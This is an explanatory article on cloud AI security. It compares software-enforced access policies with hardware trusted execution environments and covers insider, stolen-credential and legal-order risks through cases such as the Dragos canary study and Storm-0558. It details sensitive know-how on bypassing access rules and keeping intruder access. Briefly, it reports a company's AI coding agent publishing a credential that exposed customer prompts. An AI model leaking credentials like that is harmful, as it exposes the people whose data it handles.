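# Hardware-enforced and policy-enforced permissions in cloud AI, and the risk from administrator access

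## Who can reach a model and its data in a rented data centre

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A company that wants to run a large AI model often rents servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider's staff maintain the servers, the company's own staff maintain the software on them, and both groups need broad powers to do so. An administrator is a person, account or program with rights to configure, repair or control a system that others use. A permission is a rule about who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, restart a machine or use a key. Much of cloud security depends on whether an administrator's rights over a machine include rights over the model and data inside it.

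A hospital, for example, might send its patient notes over the internet to an AI developer's service and get back a summary of each. The developer runs its proprietary model on a GPU server rented from a cloud provider. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar prototype, in which an encrypted model processes sample health data in the cloud. In the hospital's case, the connection and the disks use ordinary encryption, but nobody has taken special precautions.

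### The layers of the server

The lowest layer is the hardware, which consists of processors, memory, GPUs and the wiring between them. The provider's technicians install it and replace failed parts. The next layer is firmware, the small programs that start the machine and set up its components, which are stored on chips and circuit boards. Chip manufacturers write and sign some of it, and the provider decides when to install new versions.

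The provider runs its own operating system and a hypervisor on top of the firmware. The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and divides the server among them. The physical server and this provider software together are called the host. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, but the customer who rents it (the tenant) may share the physical server with strangers.

The guest operating system runs inside the virtual machine and, in our example, is administered by the developer. It runs the inference software, which uses the trained model to answer requests. This software loads the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and uses them to process the hospital's notes. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* includes vLLM, Triton and TensorRT-LLM among its examples of inference software.

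The roles of provider and developer can overlap. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, the provider typically controls the firmware that boots a virtual machine and may also have configuration and monitoring agents running inside it. Those agents also have administrator access, even though no person operates them directly.

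The control plane is separate from the stack and consists of the administration interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete cloud resources and their permissions. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) notes that an operator who cannot get into a virtual machine may still be able to shut it down, duplicate it or rewrite its security policy from the control plane. Administrators of the developer's account can do this to the developer's resources, while the provider's staff run the control plane itself.

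The contract determines who administers the middle layers. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer who rents bare infrastructure manages the operating system, the network controls and the applications. Under "platform as a service", the provider takes over the operating system as well. Some providers go further and sell inference itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock. If our developer had offered its model that way, the provider's engineers would run nearly the whole stack.

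Each layer's security depends on the layers beneath it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states the general rule that a breach at one layer can get around the security of any layer above it. For example, however carefully the developer sets file permissions in the guest, they will not stop a hypervisor from reading the guest's memory directly.

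Engineers therefore ask what a system's trusted computing base (TCB) contains, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the system's security. For an ordinary cloud machine, ANSSI counts the hardware, the host operating system and hypervisor, the guest operating system and the application software. Bartock and colleagues use "trusted" for anything that another element relies on, and keep "trustworthy" for what deserves that reliance. The provider's hypervisor is trusted in this sense because the hospital relies on it, whether or not anyone has examined it. Once the provider's own services for identity, keys or databases handle the user's data, ANSSI regards the provider's entire environment as part of the TCB.

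### What each party wants to hide

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the participants in inference into a data owner, a model owner and a service provider. In the example, the hospital owns the data, the developer owns the model and the cloud provider provides the service.

The hospital wants to hide both the notes and the summaries from the developer and the provider, since a summary of a patient's record is about as sensitive as the record. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and architecture. A leak of the weights is unusually harmful because anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The provider has little of its own to hide in the computation, but it would like to assure its customers that it cannot see their secrets. It also worries about tenants' software, which may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host, as NVIDIA's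 *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes.

Ordinary virtualisation deals fairly well with that last fear. It protects the host from its guests and the guests from each other, but it doesn't protect guests from the host, so the hospital and the developer have only the provider's promises to rely on.

The developer and the hospital also have to worry about each other. NVIDIA describes the usual choice as a compromise. If the developer offers the model as an online service, the customer doesn't get the weights, but the developer receives the customer's data. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, its data stays there, but its administrators can copy the model. The hospital in the example uses an online service, so it has given up more than the developer has.

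In practice, the three parties are not always separate. A developer that owns its data centre is both model owner and service provider. An organisation, such as a hospital, that adapts someone else's model to its own private data may count as the model owner.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data is at rest when it is stored, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Data at rest and in transit is routinely encrypted. The hospital's note travels to the service over TLS, the protocol web browsers use for secure connections, and the developer's weights are stored on an encrypted disk. During processing, though, both are normally in memory in readable form, and ANSSI states that the provider can then read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction.

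The software turns a note into a long list of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and passes the results to the next layer of the network, repeating this through dozens of layers. Multiplying numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption produces nothing useful, so the processor needs the unencrypted inputs and weights, and its output is unencrypted too. Unlike a messaging service, which can pass encrypted messages along without reading them, an AI service has to compute on the contents.

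The note may also be readable well before it reaches the GPU. Many services end the TLS connection at a load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its own AI servers, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of user requests during a troubleshooting session. A note that was briefly in use would then be at rest in a log file, which the hospital never intended. The weights are exposed differently, because they stay in memory for as long as the service is running.

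Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is the exception to all this. The hospital could send an encrypted note and receive an encrypted summary that only it can open. This works for large models, but it is very slow. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), lists 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters this way. It estimates that encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference, so one second would become nearly three hours. The largest current models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

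Even so, progress is quick. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, needed 366 seconds to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, on one H100 GPU. Two months later You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reports that writing the reply takes 33 seconds per token with the older Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs. At that rate, a 200-token summary would take almost two hours. A hospital might accept that for an overnight batch of a few short notes, but hardly for a tool that doctors use during the day.

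Homomorphic encryption has other limits besides speed. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the method would hide the hospital's notes but not the developer's model. They also assume that the server follows the protocol. Homomorphic encryption alone does not show that the server ran the right computation, as the Confidential Computing Consortium also points out.

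### Permissions that software applies and limits that processors apply

If the notes and weights have to be readable somewhere, their safety depends on who can get access there. A policy-enforced permission is an access rule stored as a setting and applied by software, which someone with enough privilege can change or bypass. Nearly all everyday cloud permissions are of this kind, including some that look like cryptography. For example, the developer may encrypt its weights with a key held in the provider's key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that decryption then depends on authorisation in the service's policy rather than on knowledge of the key. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to allow decryption, and read them without breaking the cipher.

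A hardware-enforced permission is an access limit that the processor applies and that software on the host is not meant to be able to override. The main example is the trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the processor isolates an area of memory so that other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, should be unable to read or alter it. Someone elsewhere can check what is running in the TEE through remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware.

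The case for enforcing limits in hardware is that software with equal or greater privilege can switch off the software that isolates one process from another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of one module in an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, disabling another. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) argue in an earlier NIST report, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, that hardware can offer a stronger foundation because software and firmware are a larger target and fairly easy to modify. The strength of the protection still depends on the chip, and ANSSI does not consider current hardware protections strong enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks.

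### Every administrator in the hospital example

Without a TEE, many people and programs could read the notes or copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the privileged groups as support staff and those with access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network and data centre. *Security Model*, which the AI company Cohere wrote for customers of its encrypted service, adds the load balancer, the orchestration software that places workloads on servers, and the service's operators. The lists below apply these categories to the hospital and add the hospital's and developer's own staff.

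| Administrator | Works for | Patient notes | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and IT staff | Hospital | Yes, before sending and after the reply | No, they see only the service's answers |
| Load balancer and gateway administrators | Developer or provider | Yes, where the TLS connection ends | Not from this position |
| Guest operating system administrators | Developer | Yes, from memory, logs and temporary files | Yes, from memory or disk |
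| Engineers who release the inference software | Developer | Yes, by adding a line of logging | Yes, by having the program write them out |
| Cloud account administrators | Developer | Yes, by duplicating the machine or rerouting requests | Yes, by granting themselves use of the key |
| Orchestration administrators | Developer or provider | Yes, by opening a session in the workload or replacing it | Yes, by the same means |
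| Host and hypervisor administrators | Provider | Yes, from the virtual machine's memory | Yes, from the same memory |
| Firmware administrators | Provider | Yes, if they can install altered firmware | Yes, on the same condition |
| Control plane, identity and key service administrators | Provider | Yes, by changing permissions | Yes, by changing permissions |
| Storage administrators | Provider | Only saved notes or logs, and only with the key | Only with the key |
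| Network administrators | Provider | Only where traffic travels unencrypted | Only where traffic travels unencrypted |
| Data-centre technicians | Provider | Yes, with equipment that reads memory chips or taps their connections | Yes, with the same equipment |
| Support staff | Developer or provider | If their tools open the machine or its logs | If their tools open the machine or its storage |
| Backup, monitoring and deployment programs | Developer or provider | Whatever their accounts allow | Whatever their accounts allow |

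"Yes" in the table means that the position gives a person the technical means of access. Most of these people would break their employer's rules by using it, and many would leave a trace. A well-run company splits the roles so that few people hold several of them, but at a small developer one engineer may hold four.

The developer's rows deserve as much attention as the provider's, although public discussion of cloud privacy tends to focus on the provider. The developer's engineers have easier access because they can log in. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) treats an organisation's own insiders, such as system administrators and site reliability engineers (the staff who keep a service available), as a separate threat from privileged actors on the host. It also warns that conventional virtual machines come with interactive logins such as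 SSH, a standard tool for typing commands on a remote computer. The hospital cannot see who at the developer holds such a login.

The table omits other tenants on the same server because they administer only their own virtual machines. ANSSI notes that a tenant who broke out of a virtual machine could gain administrator privileges on the host. That tenant would then see the same memory as the provider's engineers.

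## How policy-enforced permissions work and why they are called soft

An identity and access management (IAM) system handles most permissions in a cloud. It is the part of the control plane that decides whether each request is allowed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes its decision rules in its IAM user guide. Google and Microsoft run comparable systems that differ in the details.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example rents its servers from AWS. When a request crashes the inference software, the developer keeps a copy of the request for a day so that a diagnostic program can be used to find the cause. The copies contain patient notes and are kept in a storage bucket, a named container for files. The developer has set a rule on the bucket that denies access to everyone except the diagnostic program. One of the developer's engineers now tries to open a file in the bucket.

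### One request, from login to log entry

The engineer's software signs the request with a secret key tied to the engineer's account. AWS checks the signature to establish who is asking, a step called authentication. It then gathers the facts it needs to decide whether to allow the request: the person, the action (reading a file), the file, and circumstances such as the time, the network address and whether the engineer logged in with a second factor.

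Next, AWS collects the policies that apply. A policy is a short document that allows or denies particular actions on particular resources, sometimes under conditions. Administrators can attach one to a person, to a role that several people share, or to a resource such as the bucket. They can also set limits that apply whatever other policies grant. An organisation-wide policy limits what anyone in a company's accounts can do, and a "permissions boundary" limits a particular person or role.

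AWS denies requests by default, so a request fails unless a policy allows it. It also fails if any applicable policy explicitly denies it, even if other policies allow it. If there is no explicit deny, the request must generally stay within the limits set by every policy that caps permissions, and a policy attached to either the engineer or the bucket must allow it. When the engineer and the bucket belong to different accounts, policies on both sides must allow it. Here the engineer's role allows reading every file the developer owns, but the bucket's rule denies it, so AWS refuses the request.

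The storage service enforces the decision by returning an "access denied" error instead of the file. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, can record who asked for what, when, from where and with what result. By default it records changes to settings, but customers have to switch on logging for reads of individual files.

The rule restricted the engineer as intended, but people still call such controls "soft". This informal term covers at least three weaknesses: someone may have the right to edit the rule, software beneath the enforcement point may bypass it, or outsiders may be unable to check that anyone applies it. Each weakness can occur without the others, and the remedies differ.

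### The right to edit the rule

One of the developer's administrators holds a policy that allows every action on every resource. AWS still blocks this administrator from opening a patient note, because an explicit deny in the bucket's policy overrides the general permission. But the general permission also allows the administrator to replace the bucket's policy, so they can delete the deny, read the notes and put the deny back. AWS applies its rules correctly at every step. CloudTrail will show the two policy changes, but it will show the reading only if the developer had already turned on logging for object reads. The hospital won't learn of any of this unless the developer tells it.

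The administrator could also leave the bucket alone and turn on request logging in the inference software. Every new note would then go into a log file, which may have looser access rules. Amazon's inference service, Bedrock, doesn't log full prompts and replies by default, but a customer's administrator can turn this on with one settings change. No access rule has to change, because whoever wrote the bucket's rule had existing files in mind.

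The developer can take the right to edit away from most of its staff, for instance by setting an organisation-wide policy that forbids changes to the bucket's policy. But whoever administers the organisation can lift that ban, and AWS does not apply such bans to the account that manages the organisation. The root user (the original, all-powerful login) of the account that owns the bucket can also normally replace the bucket's policy, even if that policy denies the root user everything. Amazon built in this exception because one badly written rule could otherwise lock a company out of its own data for good. A company can therefore limit the right to edit to very few people, but in a system of this design it can't easily remove that right from everyone.

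### Software beneath the enforcement point

IAM evaluates only the requests that reach it. When the provider's hypervisor reads the virtual machine's memory directly, it sends no request, so IAM does not evaluate the read and CloudTrail does not record it.

The same thing happens inside the virtual machine. If an engineer logs in as an administrator of the guest operating system, the bucket's rule does not protect the notes that the inference software is processing.

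Emergency access makes this problem worse. Companies keep break-glass access, which is emergency access with unusually high privileges, for outages and other serious incidents. When Apple introduced its own AI servers in 2024, it said that the engineers who monitor a cloud AI service can usually open a remote session with wide powers during a severe incident. Apple argued that the controls on who may open a session can be well designed, but that it is exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on the session while someone is using it.

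In the hospital example, IAM might check that the engineer is on call, that a manager has approved the session and that it will end in an hour. Once the session is open, the engineer types commands directly into the server, and IAM does not check each one. Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and accidentally copies users' sensitive data. Apple also notes that ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials because these sessions are so powerful.

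Apple was promoting a system without such sessions, so it had a reason to stress the problem. It also doesn't claim that limiting these sessions is impossible, and a company can record them or restrict the available commands. But tight limits are hard to set in advance because an engineer facing an unfamiliar failure doesn't yet know which files or processes matter, and a permission narrow enough to protect every patient note might also prevent the repair.

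### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Even if the developer's staff behave perfectly, the hospital can't tell that they do. Apple argued that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, security researchers generally have no way to verify the promise. The provider may not be able to keep it reliably either, since any new version of the software might add logging that captures user data, which an audit of the old version would not have caught.

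Zero data retention (ZDR) is the best-known promise of this sort. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it as not keeping a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that such arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software handling their requests follows it. Laws can back the promise. In mainland China, for example, providers of public generative AI services may not unlawfully keep records of use that identify a person. A law or contract gives the provider a reason to comply and the customer a remedy for a violation, but the customer first has to discover it.

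When a customer uses an intermediary, the promise depends on more companies. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to the companies that run the models. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, reports that it covers more than 600 models and 80 providers. Customers can tell OpenRouter to send one request, or all their requests, only to endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model) with a zero data retention (ZDR) policy. OpenRouter's software enforces the routing, but the provider controls what happens to the request after it arrives. The retention labels in OpenRouter's documentation reflect each provider's own terms, and the setting doesn't cover optional tools such as web search. After the events of November 2026, Rašić called the ZDR flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule".

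### What Dragos found with planted secrets

Those events began with an investigation by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that Dragos had seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are secrets planted so that any use of them reveals a leak. Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt carried unique web links and login credentials. Some of the credentials were working AWS keys, but they opened only empty accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt.

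Attackers had broken into three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest theft, which involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. During a few short windows in late October, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker was evidently copying traffic where it first arrived. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

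Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried the ZDR flag, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). That alone does not prove that those providers broke their promise, because an intruder who copies live traffic can take a prompt that the provider never stores. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The harm to the hospital would be the same as if the provider had stored the prompt, but a stricter retention policy would not have prevented such a theft.

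Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one inference marketplace, where resellers compete on price, some sellers offered the lowest rates, turned on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. Like the administrator in the hospital example, they used a setting they were entitled to change. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to servers with them. Customers did not always know they were using a marketplace. One planted key reached it through a different routing service, which had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic there and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

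The clearest sign that settings were ignored came from a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. Its systems opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The flag had no apparent effect on this behaviour. The Hacker News also reports that prompts sent to American companies hosting the lab's models triggered the same link-opening system, so customers who had chosen an American host were still sending data to the lab.

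Automatic scanners also open links, so an opened link does not show that a person read the prompt. But one case did involve people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a particular prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link and concluded that the poster was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. The poster could also have found the link in a log that held only links, but in either case someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

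The method only detects people and companies that use what they take. A provider's employee who read the hospital's notes out of curiosity would not use a planted AWS key, and neither would a company that quietly stored prompts to train a model. Dragos's findings are therefore a minimum, and the lack of a triggered canary does not prove that a provider keeps its promises.

### How OpenRouter and the providers replied

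Three days after Dragos published its research, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers, which it did not name, and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. The 125 include endpoints of providers the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter added as a precaution, so the number is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected. It is adapting the canary method for continuous use, tracing whether providers forward requests to third parties, and asking for assurances and validation before it restores any endpoint's eligibility.

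MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, replied on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. MiniMax said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. Anoni.net reports that Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised its customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

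If MiniMax's account is right, nobody there meant to break the promise. One team ran a security scanner that stored pieces of prompts the company had agreed not to keep. In 2024, Apple had warned of a similar problem, in which routine logging captures user data by accident.

Together AI, an American provider, traced a leak of customers' prompts to samples it had stored. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the prompts for software testing, with authorisation, and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five of Dragos's decoys. An internal rule permitted the copying, and the theft was possible only because the copies existed.

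*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a separate case that month, in which a security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some conversations from Notion, a maker of workplace software. According to Notion's disclosure, as summarised by Kang, Fireworks had retained data despite a contractual commitment to zero data retention. As a business customer with a signed agreement, Notion was presumably better placed to enforce a supplier's commitments than a hospital department that selects a privacy setting.

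Rašić argues that in the OpenRouter affair the system worked as designed while some providers broke their promises, and that this was not a security breach. This account fits the marketplace sellers fairly well, but not the three providers that attackers had broken into. It fits MiniMax only loosely, if the company's explanation is true.

### What policies can do that hardware cannot

Policy-enforced permissions are still needed because they can apply rules that a processor can't. A TEE can keep the hypervisor out of an area of memory, but it can't grant access based on a person's ward, job or reason for asking. The hospital may want a doctor to see summaries for the patients on her own ward, a billing clerk to see only the dates of treatment, and a researcher to see nothing until an ethics committee approves. Someone has to write these rules about roles and purposes as policies, and software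 has to apply them, even when that software runs inside a TEE.

Providers retain data for different purposes. OpenRouter's documentation distinguishes providers that train on customers' data from those that only keep it, for example to scan for abuse or to meet legal duties. Some customers will accept the second and refuse the first. A blanket ban on storage can also make some risks harder to detect. OpenAI notes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but its existing safety systems for zero data retention (ZDR) customers examine each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed a method meant to detect such patterns while remaining compatible with ZDR. A company that wants to keep some data for one purpose and forbid every other use of it needs a policy to set that limit.

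Policies are also quick to change. When an engineer leaves the developer, an administrator can remove the engineer's rights in minutes, without replacing a server or interrupting the service. Conditions can limit a permission to office hours or to people who used a second login factor, and temporary credentials expire automatically. OpenRouter could remove 125 endpoints from its ZDR list within days because the list was a policy, but the correction came too late for any prompt that a provider had already copied. The correction also depended on someone being able to edit the rule, which is the same power that worries the hospital.

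## How administrator access is abused, stolen, compelled or misused by mistake

Administrators control access rules and the systems beneath them. This power can harm customers if an insider abuses it, an outsider steals it, a government orders the provider to use it, or someone uses it by mistake. An access system barely distinguishes between these cases because it checks whether an account has a permission, not why someone is using it.

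A TEE's memory isolation is relevant to only a few of the incidents below. Most involved an identity system or a change that the account had permission to make.

### Insiders who use the access they already have

An insider starts with a valid account, a plausible reason to be logged in and knowledge of where valuable assets are kept. Permissions still limit the account, so what the insider can expose depends on their job. But permissions granted for real work often allow the harmful act too. The main remaining controls are review by colleagues, logs and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution.

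An incident at the AI company xAI is probably an example of misused administrator access. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's message. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions.

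xAI called the modification unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's code review for prompt changes. The company promised further checks on what employees could change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The review was evidently a soft control, since someone had the technical means to publish a prompt without it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Its statement in May left open who had made the change and why, so the culprit could have been a malicious employee, a careless one or someone using an employee's account.

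The change is known to have harmed Grok's answers, but not to have exposed anyone's secrets. Memory isolation would not have prevented it, because a TEE runs an altered prompt just as it would run the original. Isolation is meant to stop a different kind of insider, such as a provider's engineer who tries to read a customer's memory from the host. Remote attestation might have revealed the change, but only if xAI had included the prompt in what the hardware measured and someone outside the company had checked the result. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, but this does not prove that the running service uses them.

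### Stolen and forged credentials

A thief first obtains something the system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access key or a token. A token is a short digital statement of its holder's identity. An identity service signs it after a successful login, and other services accept it for a limited time. The thief gets the victim's rights, and the logs record the thief's actions under the victim's name. The account's permissions still apply, and an alert for unusual behaviour may catch the thief.

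Forging a token is worse than stealing one. Services check a token by its signature, so anyone who has the signing key can create a valid token for any account the key covers. The forger never logs in, so passwords and second login factors don't prevent the attack.

Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, forged tokens in this way in 2023. In May and June, it broke into mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

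The attack depended on an old key and a separate software flaw. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. It had also begun to list its consumer and business signing keys in one place without adequately updating the software meant to distinguish them. Some business services, including email, therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. With the stolen key, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

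The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security team had written an alert based on a mailbox access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June.

Microsoft then examined 46 hypotheses about the theft, but the Board concluded that the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had publicly suggested that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a machine's memory saved when it crashes, but later corrected this because it had found no dump containing the key. It also suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its network through the compromised device of an engineer from a newly acquired company, but it has produced no specific evidence of that link.

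Memory isolation would not have protected the State Department's emails, because the attackers requested them through the normal web interface, using forged tokens that Microsoft's service accepted as valid. Isolation might have protected the signing key, depending on how the group stole it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its token-signing keys into an isolated part of Windows and into hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The company also moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines, which run entirely inside a TEE. These measures make a key harder to copy, but an intruder who gained the right to request signatures could still obtain forged tokens without copying it.

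In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to impersonate administrators without stealing a signing key. The flaw was in Entra ID, the service that controls logins to Microsoft 365 and Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Each customer organisation has its own area in Entra ID, called a tenant. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes undocumented tokens that Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users. An old interface did not check which tenant these tokens came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could have acted as a Global Administrator, the role with the widest powers, in nearly any other tenant.

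The tokens bypassed customers' conditional access policies, which can require, for example, an approved device or a second login factor, so no customer setting would have helped. Nobody could revoke a token during its 24-hour lifetime. An attacker could have read users' personal details, tenant settings and some disk-recovery keys without leaving a log entry in the victim's tenant.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), lists its severity as 10, the maximum score. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, so the case is evidence of how far such access could reach rather than of harm to any customer. A TEE would have protected the memory of a customer's virtual machines from an attacker but would not have stopped the impersonation. An attacker posing as a Global Administrator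 could still have read email and files through ordinary interfaces and taken control of the customer's Azure resources.

### Why administrator rights concentrate risk

A stolen provider credential can expose every customer at once, because the provider runs the same identity and management software for all of them, whereas a stolen employee account usually exposes only what that employee can see. Storm-0558 chose to attack 22 organisations, but its key would have worked almost anywhere.

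Companies often invite one another's staff into their tenants as guests, which links the tenants. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have followed these links from tenant to tenant and gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most tenants in the world.

Administrators can also grant further rights, which makes an intrusion hard to end. Someone who holds a Global Administrator's identity for an hour can create another administrator account or add a new credential to an existing application. The intruder can then keep logging in by the new route even after the company repairs the original flaw. The attackers whom Dragos caught with planted AWS keys also tried to create new users.

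Logs should reveal such changes, but an administrator who configures logging can often switch it off or shorten how long the system keeps records. Even logs that nobody has tampered with can be incomplete or misleading. Microsoft kept the relevant logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the Storm-0558 intrusion may therefore have begun before the published date of 15 May. In the Entra case, the log would have attributed an attacker's changes to a legitimate Global Administrator. The only sign of the attack would have been a mismatched display name, which Mollema and other researchers used to write a detection rule.

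### Legal orders to the provider

A government with legal authority over a cloud provider may be able to get a customer's data without breaking in. It can order the provider to hand over the data, which the provider's administrators then retrieve using their normal access rights. The remaining controls are mostly legal, such as a judge's approval and the provider's right to object. Encryption also helps if the provider does not have the key. Otherwise, an order can expose whatever the provider can read.

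European customers worry mainly about American law, because three American companies hold roughly two-thirds of the European cloud market. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, describes the main statutes. Under the CLOUD Act, the US government can compel a provider to disclose data it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored outside the United States. An American judge must first issue a warrant, based on reasonable grounds to think that the data may be evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, including data on servers abroad. Other countries have comparable powers. China's national intelligence law, for example, obliges companies to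 assist its intelligence services inside and outside the country.

If the hospital in the example were French, storing its notes in an American provider's Paris data centre would not put them beyond the reach of these laws. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about this risk. Under oath, Carniaux could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. heise online's *Not sovereign* explains that the question concerned data from UGAP, a body that buys services for schools and town halls. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position at the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

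The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn evidence that Microsoft, Google and AWS gave to a parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld an American demand. Google said it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Microsoft said it contests such demands in court and had never disclosed data from a European public administration, but it reported one disclosure involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Because neither Microsoft nor AWS answered yes or no, Chatelain concluded that they would also comply.

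These figures are the providers' own, though given under oath, and suggest that disclosures of business and government data are rare. But Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, questioned how a company could publish an exact count when some demands are secret. Google said US rules prevented it from giving details of FISA demands, and that its transparency report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

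Memory isolation is more useful against legal orders than against the Microsoft break-ins, because a provider cannot hand over data it cannot read. AWS's Arnaud David told the inquiry that the law requires a provider to supply only data it can technically access. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer uses confidential computing (processing in an attested, hardware-based TEE) and holds the encryption keys. Both companies sell such protections and have an interest in presenting them as complete.

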